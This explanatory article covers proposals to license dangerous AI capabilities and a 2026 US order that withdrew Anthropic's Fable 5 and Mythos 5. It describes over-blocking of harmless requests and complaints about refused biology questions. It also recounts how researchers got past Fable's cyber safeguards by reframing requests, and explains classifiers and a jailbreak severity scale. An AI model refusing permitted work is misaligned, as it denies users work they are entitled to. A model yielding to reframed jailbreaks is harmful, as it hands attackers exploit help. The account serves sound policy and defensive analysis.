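# Licensing Dangerous AI Capabilities and Releasing Restricted Models Again Under Controls

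## What is a license for a dangerous AI capability?

A license, or permit, is official permission for an act that would be unlawful without it. Governments license nuclear reactors, vaccines, banks and the export of sensitive goods, and some US states license gun owners. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have argued about whether to license the most capable AI models too. Under such a rule, a company would need the government's permission to release a powerful model, or its customers would need permission to use one.

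Most AI models would fall well short of needing a license. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), an early case for licensing, would call a capability dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could manage without it. A chatbot that repeats what any library holds adds little risk. For roughly this reason, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted the bioweapon warnings of 2023. They found that Wikipedia gave pointers much like those that chatbots had given students in a widely reported MIT exercise. Those chatbots were far weaker than current models, so the finding is weak evidence about today's, but added risk still seems like the right test.

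### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Given the code of a hospital's billing system, it finds an unreported flaw overnight and writes a short program that uses the flaw to break in. The hospital's engineer would pay for this, because engineers have to locate a flaw to fix it, and a working attack is good evidence that the flaw matters. A ransomware gang would pay too, and might type nearly the same request as the engineer.

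Although the example is invented, the capability exists. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

Such a capability is usually called "dual-use" because it serves both defense and attack. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) compares an AI model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what people attach it to. If the comparison holds, a regulator who studies only the model will learn what it can do but not much about what will happen after its release. So it matters where in the chain from company to customer the government requires a license.

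### Three places for a permit

One option is to license the developer. The government would judge whether a company is fit to build models with dangerous capabilities at all, checking whether it can protect its models from theft, assesses risks before training, and keeps a record of incidents. A licensed company could release the flaw-finding model and later ones without asking again, as long as it kept to the license's conditions. Guha and colleagues describe a 2023 bill of this type from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham. It would have required "dominant" platforms, defined by their users and sales, to hold a license from a new federal office, and their top executives to certify compliance every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) should generally cover large developers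 rather than particular models or uses. Licensing is only one way to do that. The obvious weakness of licensing developers is that a fit company can still build a model that nobody should release.

A government could instead approve each release, as drug regulators do with medicines. The company in the example would submit test results showing how often the model writes a working attack and how often the safeguards stop it, and wait for a decision. Anderljung and colleagues propose a deployment license along these lines, which a developer would get and keep by showing that it meets safety standards.

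Release approval is hard to design for a general-purpose model because the model has no fixed task, as Guha and colleagues point out, so it is difficult to define a passing grade in advance. Drug regulators mostly avoid this problem, and car makers can crash-test a car because they know what crashes look like. A model's abilities can also grow after approval, when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools. Developers update their models constantly, so regulators must decide when an update becomes a new model that needs a new license. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, already faces this question. It has started to approve plans for limited changes in advance, though a plan cannot cover a new setting or a new group of patients.

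Finally, permits could be issued to users. The hospital's engineer would apply for access, show who she is and what she needs the model for, and receive a permit that the gang, ideally, could not get. Gun licenses work this way in some states, where applicants take a safety course, meet background requirements, pay a fee and sit for an interview. The Federal Select Agent Program, which governs dangerous germs and toxins in the United States, may be a closer match. Most people who possess, use or transfer these agents must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections, and security risk assessments are meant to keep bad actors away from the agents. Anderljung and colleagues cite the program as a precedent for controls on developers, but it is at least as good a precedent for licensing users, because it regulates whoever holds the agent.

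For AI users, they suggest a milder measure in which the developer runs "know-your-customer" checks when a model has some severe risks and some safe uses. A company's voluntary checks become a license system in the legal sense only when the law forbids access to people who have not passed them.

A legislature could also combine these permits or require them earlier in the process. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, whose data centers OpenAI used to train its models. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers.

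### Registration, testing, liability and bans

People often say "licensing" when they mean another kind of rule, usually registration. A company that registers a model tells the government about it and then goes ahead, whereas a company that applies for a license must wait while officials review the application, and they may refuse it. Guha and colleagues call registration a "check-the-box" activity by comparison. Lobbyists for foreign governments, for instance, must register with the US Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to the work. But a statute may use "register" for what is actually licensing. Pesticide makers in the United States must "register" their products, and the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs against benefits before deciding whether to approve them.

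A duty to test falls somewhere in between. The law could require the company to measure how well its model breaks into computers, and perhaps to publish the results, without giving any official the power to act on them. If an official had that power, the duty would become release approval. Both rules depend on good tests. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that "safe enough" is extremely hard to define, and that developers may learn to tune a model to pass the required tests without making it safer.

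Under a liability system, a company can release a model without permission, but if a gang uses it to break into a hospital's systems, the hospital can sue the company. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Courts can also learn from real harms, while a licensing office has to predict them and may forbid too much. Liability works less well when the harm is fast, irreversible or larger than the defendant can pay for, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid could be all three. Blame is also hard to assign, because the developer can argue, with some justification, that the gang was responsible.

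A ban is the simplest rule. Illinois, for example, has banned AI therapy chatbots. Banning the flaw-finding model would keep it from both the gang and the hospital, at least while the gang had no other source. A license keeps the ban but exempts those who qualify, so it appeals to people who worry about dual-use abilities but still want defenders to have them.

Few advocates want licenses for everything. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve them for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models that existed then could be too burdensome. Curl and Rozenshtein take no position on licensing, but they recommend strengthening defenses where possible over trying to keep capabilities from people who would misuse them. They argue that restrictions invite workarounds,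 concentrate power in whoever enforces them, and can degrade useful abilities along with harmful ones.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

How much any of these permits can achieve depends on where the model's weights are. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and they determine how it turns a request into an answer. They are stored as an ordinary, though very large, computer file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

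Most leading companies keep the file to themselves and sell hosted access. Customers send requests over the internet to a model running on machines the developer controls, so the developer can intervene in any request. It can add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can also keep logs, close suspicious accounts, replace the model with a retrained version, or shut down the service.

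These controls can fail because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. For example, the gang might claim to own the hospital's system and ask for help repairing it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company suspects that no developer can currently prevent jailbreaks altogether. It tries to make them narrow or expensive, watch for them and shut them down, and it keeps customer data from its Fable model for 30 days to help do this. This strategy works only for hosted models, because the developer can change the classifier for every customer the day after it learns of a jailbreak.

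An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Meta released its Llama models this way, and Smith notes that anyone could then modify them. If the developer released the flaw-finding model this way, the gang would run it on its own machines without the classifier, and perhaps train it a little further until it stopped refusing. The developer could take down the download page, but existing copies would still work.

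A license for a hosted model can be provisional. Officials can grant it, observe the results, add conditions and revoke it, although revoking it does nothing about attacks the model has already written. With open weights, the decision to release is close to final, and there is no point of access where anyone could check a user's permit. Theft of a hosted model's weights has a similar effect, because the thief then has their own copy. This is a large part of why Smith, like Anderljung and colleagues, wants security conditions to apply during development, well before anyone asks to release a model.

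### From the 2023 proposals to June 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. OpenAI also proposed that an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, should eventually inspect the most powerful AI projects and restrict what they deploy. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, put forward a framework for a US AI law, which Blumenthal's office published. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have needed a license from an independent oversight body. To get one, they would have needed programs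 for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could have audited them. The senators used "register" and "license" interchangeably. They treated export controls separately, as a way to keep advanced models from China, Russia and other adversaries.

Congress did not enact the framework, and political support for regulation weakened. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his testimony two years earlier. According to CSIS, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". In December the president created a task force to challenge state AI laws. The executive order of June 2026 invited developers to share their models with federal evaluators voluntarily, and according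 to a Hoover Institution paper it expressly ruled out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing. Yet on June 12 the government used an export-control directive to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers to comply.

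## How did the United States withdraw two AI models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had safety classifiers meant to block requests to find or exploit software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few vetted organizations could use it, for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model on similar terms since April because it considered that model too dangerous to release to the public.

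The government knew about Fable before its release. Anthropic says that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Accounts differ on whether officials approved the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had approved it. The source for Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had told officials about it several times and they had not objected.

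Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, was worried about how many organizations could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that is right, the events of the next few days gave officials an opportunity to do something that part of the government already wanted.

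### The Amazon report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its researchers tested Fable's safeguards within days of the release. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and whom Anthropic asked for an opinion, gives the fullest public description of their work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a weaker Anthropic model, to review open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable refused, but it helped when the researchers framed the task differently. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing whether a patch worked. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

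Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy had raised it on a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials sent him to Bessent. He told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. A different source told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Amazon has declined to discuss the conversations. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it does not say what they had found.

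### The ultimatum and the letter

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Accounts differ on what happened next. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. People close to Anthropic say that the government called at about 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and demanded that the company take both models down within 90 minutes. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Politico, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, asked for more time and information, and did not promise to withdraw the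 model.

These accounts conflict less than the quotes suggest. The 90 minutes would have run out at about 2:30, and the government's letter arrived at 5:21, so there was time for both an ultimatum and hours of argument. Both sides agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn that day and that Amodei did not give in. Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem depends on what officials told it during the calls, and the calls have no public record.

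The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its central demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He relied on a provision of a 2018 export-control law, which an expert told Reuters the department had never used before. He also warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He did not explain why he thought so, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics.

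By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving American users, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because export-control law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). A French engineer in Chicago therefore counted as foreign, and Anthropic would have had trouble telling her apart from her American colleagues. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, many of whom needed the models for their work. Since giving a foreign person access by mistake could have been a crime, the company shut off both models and left its older ones running.

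Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and knew that the order would produce it. This inference is plausible. Officials had spent the afternoon asking Anthropic to remove the model. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one of them said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. A rule that kept out only foreigners would have been an odd way to achieve this, because American criminals can use a jailbreak too.

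### How dangerous was the bypass?

The administration never published its evidence, so this account of its case relies on what officials told reporters. They believed that Mythos was more dangerous than any other model on the market, and that Amazon had found a way to reach part of Mythos through Fable. A White House official told Politico that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". It is not known what the NSA concluded or whether it ran any tests itself.

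Officials may have had a second concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed source, and it is unclear which group this was or how it might have gained access. Anthropic says the White House never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

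Anthropic does not deny that the underlying model, Mythos 5, is dangerous, and says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. But it argues that Amazon's technique did not unlock those abilities. According to Anthropic, Fable's classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, along with a wide margin of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic classifies Amazon's finding as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that only gets an answer to something in that margin.

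To back this up, Anthropic tried the problems from the Amazon report on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all find the same flaws. Every model that Anthropic tested could also produce the same demonstration of the one exploit. It names eight:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

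If these results are right, the Amazon report is poor evidence that Fable added to the risk. An attacker who wanted that exploit could have got it from Haiku, a small, cheap model, or downloaded Kimi and run it where US orders don't apply.

The tests are much weaker evidence about Fable in general. Anthropic described the flaws as relatively simple, and a problem that every model can solve cannot show which model is more dangerous. The same technique might also have got Fable to do harder work that Haiku could not. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report. The comparison also omits prompts, success rates and numbers of attempts, so readers cannot tell how many tries the weaker models needed. Anthropic also had a lot at stake, because it had just filed to go public after a funding round that valued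 it at $965 billion.

Moussouris's review is the closest thing to an independent check, although she got the report from Anthropic. After reading it, she sided with Anthropic, arguing that the researchers had asked only for what defenders ask for every day. In mid-June, she believed no other outside expert had read the report. Her account supports the claim that the output was ordinary, but she does not describe rerunning the tests.

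Officials had a better argument in how soon the safeguards had failed than in the output itself. Anthropic had told them that a model like this was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and Amodei had compared the dangers of the company's technology to a nuclear bomb. Two days after the release, they heard that somebody had got past those safeguards. Even if the first output obtained this way was harmless, they had reason to wonder whether the next would be. Anthropic replies that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That seems right as long as no developer can rule out such jailbreaks. But in June there was no agreement on how serious a jailbreak should be before a government intervenes, and Anthropic's reply doesn't settle that question.

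Based on the public evidence, the Amazon report looks like a weak reason for an emergency withdrawal. The government may have had a stronger reason that it kept secret.

Some people suspected that the administration acted out of a grudge against Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export limits on frontier models may sometimes be justified, pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the shutdown was "lawfare" or "extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks insisted that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that harder to believe two days after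 the shutdown, when he boasted in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that his department had already thrown Anthropic out "forever".

### Effects on customers, defenders and allies

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They had been able to use it for only about three days, and the company's other models still worked, so most customers could presumably return to whatever they had used the week before. The shutdown mattered more to them as a warning. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advising companies to start planning for AI models to become unavailable. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check users' nationality.

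The order affected security teams more, because it also took Mythos 5 from organizations that were using it to find and repair flaws. Moussouris argued that the controls hurt these defenders without slowing attackers, who could use foreign and open-weight models. That Sunday, security experts and executives asked the government in an open letter to lift the order. Reuters counted more than 80 signers, and AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026) put the number above 100.

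The open letter's signers complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, but they also wrote that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. The closer the alternatives are to Mythos, the less defenders lost by switching to them for a few weeks, and the less there was to gain from keeping Mythos away from attackers. If Mythos 5 is the best model for this work, as Anthropic claims, defenders lost more and officials had more reason to worry.

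The order applied to allies and adversaries alike. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals in his country had been piloting Fable when "a foreign government" switched it off, though a pilot could not have got very far in the three days the model was available. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the episode a "wake-up call" about depending on other countries' technology. Europe and Canada were already trying to reduce that dependence. The European Commission had proposed a package on technological sovereignty earlier in June, and Canada had published a national AI strategy with similar aims the week before. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the order also conflicted with the administration's own program for selling American AI systems to allies. These reactions all date from the first few days, and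 it is hard to tell from them whether any government or company changed suppliers.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions. Sam Liccardo, one of the four, had his office publish the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). The members asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence risk and the technical evaluations behind it. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what it would take to restore access, and who would decide. They requested a reply by June 26 and offered to arrange a classified discussion if necessary.

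The government began to restore access on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, faced questions about the order at a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have tested Fable's original and revised safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

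## On what conditions were the restricted models released again?

On June 26, two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick let a list of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to customers worldwide on July 1.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. A government can make a dangerous model acceptable by limiting either who uses it or what it will do. For Mythos 5, officials had a list of companies to review, which they could do fairly quickly. Fable 5 is open to anyone, so its return depended on its safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic also made promises to the government that cover both models and later ones.

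### Who could use Mythos 5

Lutnick's June 26 letter listed the approved organizations in an annex. Its main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the license requirement for those organizations "and their foreign national employees", as well as for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 organizations were approved, including government agencies. Anthropic said they "operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026).

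The clause on foreign employees solved the practical problem that had taken the models offline. A French engineer in Chicago, for example, could use Mythos 5 if her employer was on the list, and Anthropic needed to know only who employed her.

Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that a model ends up with someone other than the approved user. Semafor reports that officials had worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too close to China, and reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. A list of American organizations is a sensible response to that worry but does nothing about jailbreaks, so the first step of the return fits the reported concern about China better than it fits the Amazon report.

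Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls, and nobody needed a license anymore. Anthropic still did not reopen Mythos 5 to its foreign partners in Project Glasswing. It said it was coordinating with the government to expand access, and it was still saying so in September, when it released the next version to American organizations only. The company may have had its own reasons for caution, but the restriction seems to have continued for months as an informal understanding with the government.

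### What Fable 5 would do

Fable's classifiers work from a list of what people might ask for. In a description published in early July, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Writing ransomware is one example.
- High-risk dual uses are normal work for security professionals but dangerous in the wrong hands, such as writing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.
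- Low-risk dual uses lean toward defense. They include finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and reading logs.

Anthropic wants to block everything in the top two categories and would prefer to allow most of the rest. But a classifier that stopped exactly at the boundary would let some dangerous requests through, so Anthropic also blocks many low-risk requests and, by accident, some benign ones. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and had already made it wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

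The new classifier targets the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest Fable may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

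The 99% figure covers one technique, so it is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem but weak evidence about the next jailbreak, which somebody will presumably design to look different. The fallback is also a little strange, since Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, though Opus has safeguards and may refuse. If Anthropic is right that the output was ordinary, the new classifier does little to keep it from attackers, and its value would be in closing a route that might have led to something worse.

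### Missed attacks and false alarms

An example with invented numbers shows the downside of a wider margin. Suppose Fable receives 100,000 coding requests in an hour, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and Anthropic blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. Most attacks score high, but a few well-disguised ones score low, and some honest debugging requests score high.

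| Safety margin (invented numbers) | Blocks scores above | Attacks missed, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80 | 10 | 500 |
| Wide | 50 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Very wide | 20 | 1 | 12,000 |

Widening the margin from narrow to wide stops seven more attacks and adds 2,500 false alarms, or about 360 per additional attack stopped. Widening it again to very wide stops only two more attacks and adds 9,000 false alarms, or 4,500 per additional attack stopped. Because attackers are rare, most blocked requests are harmless at every setting. The narrow margin blocks more than five harmless requests for each attack it catches, and the very wide margin blocks about 120.

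Whether 4,500 false alarms are too many for one attack depends on what the attack would do and how much a false alarm harms the user. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes false alarms less disruptive, because a user with a debugging problem still gets an answer, and often a good one. So it makes sense for Anthropic to accept a wider margin than it would if Fable refused those requests outright.

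Better training can reduce both kinds of error at once if the classifier learns to tell attackers from engineers more reliably. But that takes time, and Anthropic was trying to get a withdrawn model back on the market.

CAISI reportedly praised both the old and new safeguards on Fable, which is slightly awkward for the government. If the old safeguards were already that good, it is hard to see why their failure against one narrow technique justified an emergency order, or why adding one classifier made it safe to end the order. Perhaps the testers meant something more limited. Anthropic's summary gives no success rates for the testers' attacks, and the company had an incentive to pass on the most flattering phrase.

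### What Anthropic owes the government

Lutnick's letter of June 30 rests on three promises. As Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer version with four commitments:

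1. It will give government evaluators earlier and wider access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. They can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's staff on hand to help.
2. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and send them its threat reports before publication.
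3. It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and its competitors toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic says that the list includes existing work, and that it had been doing tests with the government before releases for nearly two years. More early testing might not have prevented the June crisis, since the long testing before Fable's release missed Amazon's bypass. The promise to share information quickly seems more relevant, because the administration had complained that Anthropic did not take the report seriously enough. The company now has to tell officials about significant jailbreaks itself.

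Anthropic did not promise to wait for permission before releasing a model, but Lutnick can still stop a release because he reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The specific terms of the commitments are undisclosed.

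Anthropic's public list of promises sets no deadline for sharing a jailbreak and specifies no amount of computing power. Vagueness usually suits the party making a promise, but here it makes a breach easier to find, because Lutnick's department decides whether Anthropic has kept its word.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further and argues that "no one knows" what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. This overstates the case a bit, since the public knows about the reported bypass, the classifier that blocks it and the tests by CAISI. But nobody outside the talks knows what standard the models had to meet, or whether Lutnick would have lifted the controls if the classifier had blocked 95% of attempts. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that the government had worked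 to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is too vague to show what the standard was.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's answer to the missing standard is a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four criteria feed into the score:

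- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or learn the technique.

Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

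Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious, because nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Under this rule, the Amazon finding would probably also be a CJS-0, since Anthropic claims that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. But that comparison covered only simple flaws, so a careful reviewer would have to try the technique on harder problems before rating it CJS-0.

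The moving baseline is harder to judge. It makes sense for any single jailbreak, because blocking what attackers can get elsewhere achieves little, but it could let careless companies lower the standard for the whole industry. Once two or three companies release models with a dangerous ability and weak safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a fourth company's model would score low, and that company would have less reason to fix it.

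Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how strongly to respond to a jailbreak, and it promises to start deploying countermeasures against the worst ones as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It describes the scale as an early draft and has invited criticism. The scale would have given both sides something definite to argue about on June 12, though it is less clear whether a low score would have satisfied officials.

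### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected it might have to release the model in stages. Then two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. According to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information, Lutnick also called Sam Altman and advised against even a staged launch until other agencies had approved it. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

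The preview began on June 26, the same day as Lutnick's letter about Mythos. About 20 government-approved companies got access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected such tight limits.

An unnamed source told Axios that officials were concerned about "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly supports that concern. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, on a test of writing exploits. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "critical" level in its risk framework.

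OpenAI handles suspicious requests somewhat differently from Anthropic. In higher-risk cases, if a classifier flags an answer while Sol is generating it, the system can pause while a larger model checks the whole conversation to determine whether to withhold the answer. This should reduce false alarms, though honest users sometimes have to wait.

During the preview, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

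The two cases differ most in their legal form. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop and threatened criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request and described its situation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government shut down its main competitor's best models, so the order almost certainly influenced its decision. OpenAI said it accepted the limits because they were "the strongest path to broader availability", but added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

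The request disrupted customers much less than the order did. The public waited 13 days for a model it had never had, whereas Anthropic's customers lost one they were already using. Officials also acted for a different reason. The public had not yet had a chance to break GPT-5.6's safeguards, so officials considered the model's abilities enough to justify a delay.

### How the restrictions changed after July

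Within days of Fable's return, some users complained that it was weaker than before. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions complaints that Fable refused basic biology questions and was more restricted on coding tasks. The coding complaint is consistent with the new classifier, and Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

The biology restrictions were probably in place from the start, though customers had only had three days in June to notice them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that Fable could give real help to somebody developing a biological weapon and because building a precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

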